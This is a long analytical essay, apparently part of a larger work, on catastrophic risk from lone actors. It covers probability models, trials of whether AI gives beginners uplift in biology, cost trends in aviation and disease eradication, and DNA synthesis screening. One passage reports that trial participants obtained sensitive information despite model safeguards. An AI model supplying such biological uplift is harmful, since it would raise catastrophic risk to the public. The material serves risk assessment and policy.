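For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he used a proxy, counting author names on work published from 2008 to 2015 and indexed under "genetic techniques" in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. He found 585,004 publications with more than 1.5 million distinct author names, about 179,765 of which appeared on five or more publications.

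If each of these authors had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilization, *EP* would be 0.18 and the median lifetime 3.9 years. Sotos doesn't combine the two figures this way. His near-term case assumes 10,000 capable people, each with a one in 10 million chance per year, which gives a 1 per cent chance of collapse within about ten years. In a later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he uses one in a million and calculates a median lifetime of 231 years for 3,000 capable biologists and 23 years for 30,000.

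The result of under four years is not a forecast, because the 179,765 authors are people who might be able to use a civilization-ending genetic technique if somebody described one. Sotos says that far fewer of them engineer organisms. *E* should include only those who can both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and good defences would lower it. The count better indicates how quickly *E* could rise after a bad discovery. If *E* did reach 179,765, keeping the combined risk at 10⁻⁵ per year would require *P*, each person's annual chance of causing the catastrophe, to be no more than about 1 in 18 billion.

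Assuming a constant *E* is also optimistic if the field keeps growing. If it grows by 1 per cent a year, a calculated median of 600 years falls to about 190.

### Unequal people and an unknown average

Everyone in the basic model has the same *P*. Sotos writes that any spread of *P* around its mean would lower survival, which would make his results the best case for a given mean. This is correct if the spread consists of known differences between people, but wrong if it represents uncertainty about a value that everyone shares.

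When people differ in their chance of ending civilization, survival is less likely than if everyone had the average chance, because the probabilities that each person refrains multiply. If two people each have a one-half chance per year of ending civilization, it survives the year with probability ½ × ½, or a quarter. If one is certain to end it and the other never would, the average is still one half, but civilization cannot survive. For small chances the effect almost disappears. Sotos shows in the later paper that as long as nobody's chance exceeds about 0.1, a person three times as dangerous as normal counts as three normal people. By the same rule, a malevolent superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance per year would count as 50,000 biologists at one in a million each. A protector can therefore ignore most of the variation and work with the sum of the chances.

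Uncertainty about a shared *P* has the opposite effect. For the same 179,765 authors, the chance of surviving 20 years is under 3 per cent if *P* is known to be one in a million. If *P* is instead equally likely to be 1.9 in a million or 0.1 in a million, the mean is unchanged, but the chance of survival is practically zero in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, which averages 35 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that *P* is below its mean.

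This makes little difference to a protector planning for next year, though. Over a single year, the risk is 15 per cent with the uncertain *P* and 16 per cent with the known one. The difference grows in later years because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower value more likely.

The figure of one in a million also has two different meanings. Sotos uses it as each capable person's yearly chance of attacking, which implies that civilization will probably end within four years. Bostrom uses it as the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual at all. On Bostrom's meaning, the expected number of such people among 179,765 authors is 0.18, and there is an 84 per cent chance that there are none. If the trait is lasting, an attack doesn't become more likely over time unless new people join the field or existing ones change. Nobody has the evidence to say which meaning is closer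 to the truth, and the authors may not resemble the general population.

### How many attackers it takes

Sotos assumes that one attacker is always enough to cause a catastrophe, while Bostrom does not specify how many are needed. A general formula explains Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk.

Suppose the residual has *R* members and the number of attackers needed lies somewhere between one and *R*, with each order of magnitude equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). If the range covers *D* orders of magnitude, so that *D* = log₁₀*R*, the chance that a smaller residual of *n* people is still sufficient is

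log₁₀(*n*)/*D*

With all *R* people, this fraction equals 1. Halving the residual subtracts log₁₀2 (0.30) from the numerator, which removes 0.30/*D* of the risk. Cutting the residual to a tenth subtracts 1, which removes 1/*D*.

| Orders of magnitude (*D*) | Risk removed by halving the residual | Risk removed by a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 8% | 25% |
| 6 | 5% | 17% |

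Bostrom's figures therefore correspond to a range of three to six orders of magnitude. Even a campaign that turned nine out of ten potential destroyers into peaceful citizens would cut risk by far less than tenfold.

The result depends on where the range lies as well as how wide it is. Bostrom illustrates his reasoning with a technology that might let an average individual kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Even at a million deaths each, killing 1.2 billion people would take at most 1,200 attackers. A residual of 8,000 who all succeeded would be more than enough in every case, so halving it to 4,000 would not reduce the risk. The illustration yields his 5 or 10 per cent only if most members of the residual fail or never try.

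In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the number of capable people halves the yearly risk, as long as that risk is small. The two disagree because they assume different frequencies of attack. Bostrom imagines a world where thousands of people will act once they can, so the outcome depends only on whether there are enough of them. When an attack by anyone is unlikely in a given year, the risk falls in proportion to the number of capable people.

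If one attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a protector working on the last tenfold cuts is dealing with an expected number of willing and able attackers well below one. If that number is 0.18, halving it nearly halves the chance that such a person exists. Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives is justified for easy nukes, but not for a technique that only a few thousand people can use. Bostrom already concedes part of this by making an exception for screening laboratory staff.

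### Evidence on intent and competence

History gives only weak evidence about how many people would destroy civilization if they could. The usual example of a group with both the motive and the money is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Bostrom notes that Aum and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. Aum's case is good evidence that extreme intent exists, but it suggests that intent and money are not enough to cause a catastrophe. Because Aum was an organization, we can learn little from it about people who work alone.

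Lone attackers have killed far fewer people than the 1.2 billion who would die in the catastrophe considered here. Anders Breivik, who planned and acted alone, murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them by himself. The Ivins case is more worrying for a protector because it involved a trained insider with legitimate access. But neither man was trying to destroy civilization. Two cases can't establish a rate, and extrapolating from them to a death toll about 16 million times Breivik's would be guesswork.

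Most terrorists use violence to achieve some other goal, so governments may be able to bargain with them or remove their reason for attacking. People who want universal destruction for its own sake are probably a much smaller group, and they may also be less connected and less competent. Catastrophic attacks have looked feasible for some time but haven't happened. Perhaps they are harder than they look, the people who want them are not very capable, or existing prevention works better than its critics assume. Any of these explanations would lower the estimated risk from lone individuals.

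*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to technological limits. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, the rarity of past attacks offers no reassurance once the means improve. Aum fits this explanation fairly well. For lone individuals, both explanations predict very few attacks so far, so the record can't show which is right.

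Trained biologists already have some of the means for a biological attack, so their record provides a partial test, though a weak one. Sotos's 179,765 authors represent about 1.4 million person-years over the eight years he studied. If each had a one in a million chance per year of attempting an attack, the expected number of attempts would be 1.4, and the chance of seeing none would still be almost a quarter. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion, the rate for lone individuals in the invented example, would take thousands of times as much data.

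Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who helped develop the risk-chain model, argue that AI companies concentrate on a lone "virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). If the invented table resembled the real world, they would clearly be right, because lone individuals account for only a thousandth of its total.

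### Trials of whether AI helps beginners

The ranking could change if AI gave many more people the skills for a biological attack. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that high barriers to entry have kept the number of capable people small and misuse unlikely, and that AI could now turn amateurs into serious threats. This would raise *E* in Sotos's model. Several studies have measured parts of this effect.

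Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and the goals, but no protocols and no training beyond safety and the use of AI. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

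Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is well within chance, and with only nine successes the trial could hardly have detected a modest effect. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results best fit a small benefit of uncertain size, and they make a large one unlikely for the models of that summer.

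In the internet group, about one beginner in fifteen finished the core tasks in two months without a teacher. But these beginners had a laboratory, reagents and a legal project, and the trial did not test whether anyone could obtain a dangerous agent, avoid detection or cause an outbreak.

AI helped much more in tests done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did only one or the other. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information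 despite the models' safeguards.

On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the beginners with AI also beat the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, which makes the result less impressive. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent and experts scored 22 per cent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help. Evidently, the beginners either made the AI's answers worse or failed to ask for the information it could provide.

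One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by working with their hands. Better AI advice would do little for a lone beginner if that were the only barrier, but bad advice was also part of the barrier in the 2025 trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently been wrong. Models from 2026 advise more accurately, so the trial is weaker evidence about current AI. Their improved accuracy doesn't show how many more beginners would now succeed, because correct advice is easier to score than successful laboratory work.

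Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard at all, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. AI can also teach some manual skills directly. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, junior scientists with a week of training on one such system matched experts at a single procedure. But they were already scientists, and a whole project requires much more than one procedure.

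Government testing also suggests that AI can help more than the 2025 trial found. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best models up to 60 per cent above its PhD-level baseline on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely as those using the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. But planning is only one step, and the 2025 trial suggests that many beginners who have help with it still fail later.

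A survey of forecasters gives some idea of how much a gain in skill might raise the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. The respondents' median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI, both much too high. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

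The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median risk then rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in beginners' success rate only about doubled the risk, as one would expect if other steps in the chain are also difficult. These forecasts are uncertain. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. They also concern an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, which is 12,000 times smaller than the catastrophe in the invented example.

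In that example, multiplying the danger from lone individuals by 1.4 or 2.6 would raise it from 0.00001 per year to 0.000014 or 0.000026. Neither increase would change the ranking. The danger from individuals would have to grow ninefold to match that from small cells and 900-fold to match that from states, assuming AI gave cells and states no help. AI would probably have to remove the hardest step to cause an increase that large, and average scores over many tasks are a poor guide to whether it has.

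Trials of beginners may also test the wrong people. If weak actors overtake strong ones as the chain gets shorter, people with some training should become dangerous before complete novices do, and Ivins was an expert. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, and adds that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. The difference between experts and beginners matters to a protector because trained people are fewer and mostly work in places it can identify.

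## Checking whether later cuts cost more: aviation, safety engineering and disease eradication

The argument for watching everyone begins with the claim that the cheapest and largest reductions in risk come first, so each tenfold cut costs more than the one before. Airlines, makers of industrial safety systems and public health agencies have all cut a risk many times over, and their records can be used to test this claim roughly.

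The test concerns the cost of each cut, not the cost per life saved. Each cut saves fewer lives than the one before, so a protector can reach a point where the next isn't worth making even if cuts never get more expensive.

### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures air safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. MIT News' *Study* gives his worldwide figures, which include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The last column below shows the value of each improvement, calculated from these figures at $10 million per death prevented, the amount Jones used for AI risk.

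| Period | Chance of death per boarding | Value of the improvement, per boarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | $15.24 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | $5.64 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | $3.99 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | $2.44 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | $0.54 |

The risk fell 39-fold, or about 1.6 tenfold cuts, at a fairly steady 7 per cent a year. It fell further on airlines in the United States. In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration set a goal of cutting the fatality rate by 80 per cent by 2007. According to Barnett (2015), the risk per boarding fell 58-fold, from 1 in 2.2 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 127.2 million in 2007–15.

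The most recent year, 2025, was worse than average. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 38.7 million flights, against a five-year average of six accidents and 198 deaths (IATA 2026). The five-year accident rate has still fallen, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports a 60 per cent fall in the fatal accident rate between the last two decades. Boeing leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025 because investigators have not settled its cause. Including it would raise the decade's fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but deaths on board from 1,115 to 1,356.

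Passengers did not pay more for any of this. The average domestic fare in the United States was $387 in 2025, 37.3 per cent below 1995 after inflation, according to the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *2025 Annual Average Domestic Air Fare Decreases from 2024* (2026). That figure omits baggage and other optional fees, which have grown, but *Industry Review*, from the trade body Airlines for America, includes them and still finds domestic travel about 50 per cent cheaper in 2025 than in 1979. Worldwide, IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026) estimates that a return trip with fees cost 28.6 per cent less in 2025 than in 2016. Fares have risen in 2026 because of fuel prices, not safety.

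The fall in fares rules out a steep rise in the cost of each successive cut in risk. If every halving of the risk had added much more to the ticket price than the one before, fares would probably not have fallen by half over forty years of halvings. The fall doesn't prove that safety was cheap, because deregulation and fuller aircraft also lowered fares, and flying might have become cheaper still without the safety spending.

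This is partly because engineers brought a new tool to whichever cause of death was then the largest, instead of further refining one method. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations, with fatal accident rates of 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights. Navigation displays and terrain warnings in the third generation cut the rate at which pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground by 87 per cent. Computerized controls in the fourth, which keep the aircraft within safe limits, cut loss-of-control accidents by 91 per cent.

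Airbus sells most of the fourth-generation fleet and has an interest in crediting the aircraft. The rates also come from different periods, so better training and air traffic control account for some of the difference. Even so, part of the next cut will probably need no extra spending, because airlines would replace their old aircraft anyway. Fourth-generation jets made 59 per cent of flights in 2025. If they made all of them at their present accident rate, the overall rate would halve without another invention.

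### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and other hazardous industries make tenfold cuts more explicitly. A typical safety function consists of a sensor that detects high pressure, a controller that selects the response and a valve that shuts. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for these functions, each with a tenth of the failure probability of the level below. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) sets out the standard's requirements. The table covers functions that a plant needs less than once a year, and uses the simpler of the standard's two methods for deciding how much redundancy to require.

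| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Faults each part must survive | Rigour of development records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 0 | Low |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0 | Low |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | Medium |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | High |

The step from SIL 1 to SIL 2 may need only a better device or more frequent tests. Each of the next two steps adds a backup to every part of the chain, stricter project management, more thorough inspection and, for software, automatic checks of error-prone code.

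How fast costs rise depends on how the engineer gets the extra reliability. Testing more often is the expensive way. Suppose a single device fails silently at a constant rate *λ* and technicians test it at intervals of *T*. The chance that it is broken when the plant needs it averages about *λT*/2, so a tenfold cut takes ten times as many tests, and a second tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many as at the start. Lundteigen notes that extra tests compensate for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

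In theory, backups are much cheaper. If valves each fail 1 time in 100, independently of one another, two will fail together 1 time in 10,000 and three 1 time in a million. Each extra valve costs the same as the last and reduces the chance that all of them fail by a factor of 100, which is two tenfold cuts.

Adding valves reduces risk much less if their failures are not independent. Suppose, as an invented case, that 5 per cent of failures come from something the valves share, such as a power supply or a mistake in the specification. The chance of failure is 0.01 with one valve, about 0.0006 with two and about 0.0005 with three. The third valve makes almost no difference because the shared fault alone contributes 0.0005. Reducing the risk further means finding mistakes in the specification and design, which is why the requirements for documentation and review grow at the upper levels. The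 standard also requires a minimum number of backups, even when the calculations look good without them, because engineers can put optimistic failure rates into the formula.

Prices broadly fit this picture. Yokogawa, which supplies such equipment, states in *Right-Size Your Safety Instrumented Systems* that higher levels raise the price, often more than proportionally. This is a general remark, so the premium could be anywhere from modest to severe. Esparza and Hochleitner (2010) warn that an overdesigned system also causes more false shutdowns of the plant, which can themselves be dangerous.

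Engineers also treat a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 as unrealistic for a single safety function, and some industries won't use SIL 4, although railway signalling depends on it. A designer who needs more safety than that changes the plant so that the dangerous pressure arises less often or an independent barrier contains it. The premise that later cuts cost more holds within one safety function, but less well for the whole plant, where the designer can make the next cut somewhere else.

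### Smallpox and polio

When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The campaign cost about $300 million up to 1979, and the countries where smallpox was endemic paid two-thirds of that. Spread evenly, the total comes to about $23 million a year, or around $2 per case in 1967. In 1977, after an outbreak in Somalia, there were just over 3,000 reported cases, so the same yearly sum came to about $7,000 per case.

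The last cut in smallpox risk was the cheapest of all, because it removed the need to keep paying for the earlier ones. The last natural infection occurred in October 1977, and governments then stopped vaccinating the public. The United States alone had been spending an estimated $150 million a year on vaccination and related precautions, so its savings would have covered the cost of the whole world campaign in two years. An accountant who looked only at the cost per case, which had risen more than a thousandfold by 1977, might have recommended ending the campaign before it finished.

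Polio has gone differently so far. When WHO and its partners launched the Global Polio Eradication Initiative in 1988, polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. By 2000, wild virus was causing fewer than 1,000 cases a year. The initiative has spent more than $20 billion, most of it since 2000 on the remaining fraction of 1 per cent. Wild cases fell to 6 in 2021, nearly five tenfold cuts below the starting point, then rose to 99 in 2024, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

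The budget for 2022 to 2026 was $4.8 billion, or $960 million a year, and most of it goes to keeping polio out of places it has already left. WHO has warned that if the effort stopped, the world could see 200,000 new cases a year within a decade. If that forecast is right, the programme costs about $4,800 per case averted. Dividing the annual budget by the remaining cases instead gives $160 million per case at the 2021 level and about $10 million at the 2024 level, but this leaves out the cases that the spending prevents.

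Biology explains much of the difference between the two diseases. Almost everyone infected with smallpox developed an unmistakable rash, so health workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people nearby. Only about 1 in 200 polio infections causes paralysis, and the virus can circulate for months before anybody notices. The oral polio vaccine, the initiative's main tool, contains a live, weakened virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse where few people are immune. Such strains caused more than 1,000 cases in 2020, and the initiative has to eliminate them too before it can finish.

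### When later cuts become cheaper

Each of these fields kept its costs down for a reason that does not apply everywhere.

Aviation investigators can learn from frequent accidents without waiting for a disaster. Of the 51 accidents in 2025, 43 killed nobody, among them tail strikes and landing gear collapses. However, IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the investigation reports they owed for accidents between 2019 and 2023. Industrial engineers also need extensive operating data. Lundteigen cites a suggested minimum of 30 million hours of use, across at least ten applications, before a manufacturer relies on a device's record. A thousand devices running continuously would take about 3.4 years to reach that total.

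It also matters that nobody is trying to defeat safeguards such as terrain warnings. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and suicide from its accident statistics, so its low rates cover only physical hazards and human error. Where people do interfere, the threat can grow. Between 2023 and 2025, reports of satellite-navigation jamming rose by 67 per cent and reports of spoofing, in which someone feeds an aircraft a false position, rose by 193 per cent.

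The clearest example is the Germanwings crash of March 2015, caused by a lone actor. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door, which worked as designed and kept the captain out. He flew the aircraft into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Barnett's figures include deliberate attacks and still fell, so progress is possible against an adapting opponent. But they probably fell more because of a drop in accidents, which are far more numerous than attacks.

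Smallpox became cheap to control because the virus could be eradicated. It had no animal host and left no lifelong carriers, so once the last chain of infection ended, no new one could start. Eradicating polio may yet bring the same saving. Airlines will always have to pay for safety on every flight, because gravity and weather are permanent hazards.

### Applying the conditions to lone actors

Lone actors do badly on all three counts, starting with learning. In the invented example, the chance that individuals cause a catastrophe is 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years on average, which is too rare for anyone to learn from. Failed attempts would be more common, but if one serious attempt in a thousand succeeded, there would still be only one serious attempt per century. By comparison, aviation investigators had 51 accidents to study in a single year.

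A protector can partly make up for this by testing its own defenses. Technicians check whether a valve closes before an explosion can happen, and a government could likewise pay testers to try to buy dangerous materials under false names. It could run thousands of these tests a year. They would reveal careless suppliers and broken procedures, but not plans that no tester had thought of.

Attackers' ability to adapt is harder to overcome. Backups multiply safety only when they fail independently, and an attacker looks for circumstances in which they fail together. If three checkpoints each miss 1 per cent of dangerous orders at random, only one dangerous order in a million gets past all three. But if they all use the same list of forbidden items, anyone who finds a dangerous item missing from the list can get past all of them. Shared faults, which caused 5 per cent of failures in the valve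 example, might account for nearly all successful attacks. This is a reason to expect the cost of later cuts to rise faster against attackers than against mechanical failure, unless the protector pays for different kinds of safeguards.

The desire for mass destruction cannot be eradicated the way smallpox was. Smallpox spread only from one person to another, whereas a person can develop this desire without ever meeting anyone who shared it. Even a protector that identified every dangerous person alive today would have to keep checking people born later. Some attackers imitate earlier ones, so breaking that chain might help, but it would not stop solitary or deluded attackers.

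But an attack needs means as well as a motive, and the means might be abolished instead. Between 1993 and 2013, for example, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Terrorists can no longer steal that material, and turning the fuel back into weapons would take an enrichment plant. Laboratories also destroyed or handed over their smallpox samples after the disease was eradicated, until only two declared stocks remained, one in the United States and one in Russia.

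On the earlier upper estimate, ending the danger from lone individuals is worth $120 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would be worth paying up to $4 trillion once for a measure that ended the danger permanently and had no later costs.

But smallpox also shows how eliminating the means of causing a catastrophe can fail. In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s. Destroying the two remaining stocks would prevent their theft, but it would not stop a skilled team from rebuilding the virus with purchased DNA. And because most people born since 1980 have never had the vaccine, far fewer people would be immune to a release today than in 1967.

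The analogy with eradication therefore holds when the means are scarce materials, such as enriched uranium, and weakens the more they consist of information. Nobody can collect and destroy every copy of a published viral sequence. A protector can still control the steps between the sequence and a working virus, or make the virus less harmful with vaccines, but it has to keep doing so for as long as the information exists. Its costs would then be more like those of polio than smallpox, because it would have to pay every year and the risk would return if it stopped.

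## Pricing targeted controls and defences

Before it watches anybody, a protector can restrict the materials, equipment, knowledge or services that an attack needs. Every such control leaks. How much it leaks depends on coverage, the share of dangerous attempts that meet the control at all, and on detection, the share of those attempts that it stops:

residual = 1 − (coverage × detection)

With coverage and detection both at 90 per cent, 19 per cent of attempts get through, which falls short of one tenfold cut. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts requires both to be about 99.5 per cent. Perfect detection with 90 per cent coverage still lets 10 per cent through, so better screening technology can't make up for suppliers that don't use it.

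The cost of raising coverage depends on how many suppliers there are. In a hypothetical market for a dangerous ingredient, ten firms make 90 per cent of sales, 90 smaller firms make 9 per cent, 900 even smaller firms make 0.9 per cent, and so on. Inspecting a firm costs $100,000 a year and works perfectly. The last column is based on the earlier upper estimate that ending the danger from lone individuals is worth $120 billion a year, and on the assumption that all such individuals need this ingredient.

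| Share of attempts stopped | Extra firms to inspect | Extra cost per year | Most it is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 90% | 10 | $1 million | $108 billion |
| From 90 to 99% | 90 | $9 million | $10.8 billion |
| From 99 to 99.9% | 900 | $90 million | $1.08 billion |
| From 99.9 to 99.99% | 9,000 | $900 million | $108 million |

If attackers buy from the same firms as everybody else, as the table's figures assume, the protector should stop at 99.9 per cent. If attackers instead look for a firm that nobody inspects, the first ten inspections achieve very little, and most of the benefit arrives only when the last small supplier joins. The early cuts would then be poor value and the final one excellent value, as with smallpox.

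Attackers can also try again. Suppose a control lets through one attempt in ten. If refused buyers face no consequences and keep trying, they will all succeed eventually. The share who succeed falls to about 18 per cent if half of all refusals lead to an arrest, and to 10 per cent if every refusal does. Reporting refused orders to the police can therefore matter as much as recognizing a larger share of dangerous orders.

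### Nuclear material

Targeted control works best on nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs fissile material that is very hard to make. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity, yet the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, mostly for plants to produce fissile material. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude weapon would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had plutonium. If he was right, the difficulty of getting plutonium is the main thing stopping lone individuals from building bombs.

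Nuclear controls restrict ordinary people's liberty very little. As Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* points out, the average person has no need to trade uranium privately, and nobody has an innocent private reason to do something that resembles a nuclear test.

The gaps in control are in the existing stockpiles of weapons material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international inspection only in states without nuclear weapons, so the large military stocks depend on their owners' guards and record-keeping. When a stock is large, keeping a high percentage of it safe can still mean losing enough for several weapons. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, which would have made about 20,000 warheads. If guards had kept 99.9 per cent of it safe, they would still have lost enough for 20.

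A further tenfold cut by guarding alone would mean keeping 99.99 per cent of the stock safe. Diluting nine-tenths of the stock achieves the same cut without better guarding, and leaves less to guard in every later year. Neither measure reduces the risk from states that already have bombs, and states account for 90 per cent of the total risk in the invented example.

### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. One test can't measure how often suppliers would fill orders for other pathogens, but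 a failure rate of 95 per cent on a notorious one suggests that voluntary screening was giving very little protection.

American rules became stricter on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy, NSTM-6. It replaces a 2024 framework that also attached its requirements to federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new terms. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records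 for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main gap in NSTM-6 is that it binds scientists with federal grants, who are not the likely attackers. It stops an attacker only if certified suppliers also screen their private customers, and NTI notes that nothing requires this. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to screen. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would close much of the gap by requiring sellers to screen. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would cover every company selling to customers in the United States and test them with audits and simulated attacks. Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

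The charity Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the companies that screen, the formula gives

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

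so 28 per cent of attempts would still get through. That is far better than 95 per cent, but it is only about half of a tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale.

Both targets are shares of companies, but the formula needs shares of dangerous orders. If the companies that don't screen are tiny, a randomly chosen order is much more likely to be screened than the share of companies suggests. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen can avoid screening entirely. This is why Monrad and colleagues add a target called strategic ambiguity, which means that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through. Ambiguity is a cheap way to make attackers behave more like ordinary customers, but it depends on a secret that thousands of buyers and sellers could reveal.

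Suppliers outside the United States limit what American law can achieve. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent. If no Chinese provider screened its orders, perfect screening everywhere else would still leave about 34 per cent of providers selling unscreened DNA.

Most of the running cost probably goes on staff who verify customers and investigate flagged orders, since free, open-source screening software already exists. Manufacturers evidently think the expense is bearable. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Firms that screen orders currently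 compete with rivals that don't, so they gain if everyone must pay. Large firms may also welcome a fixed cost that burdens small ones more. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) treats regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, as one of the main policy challenges.

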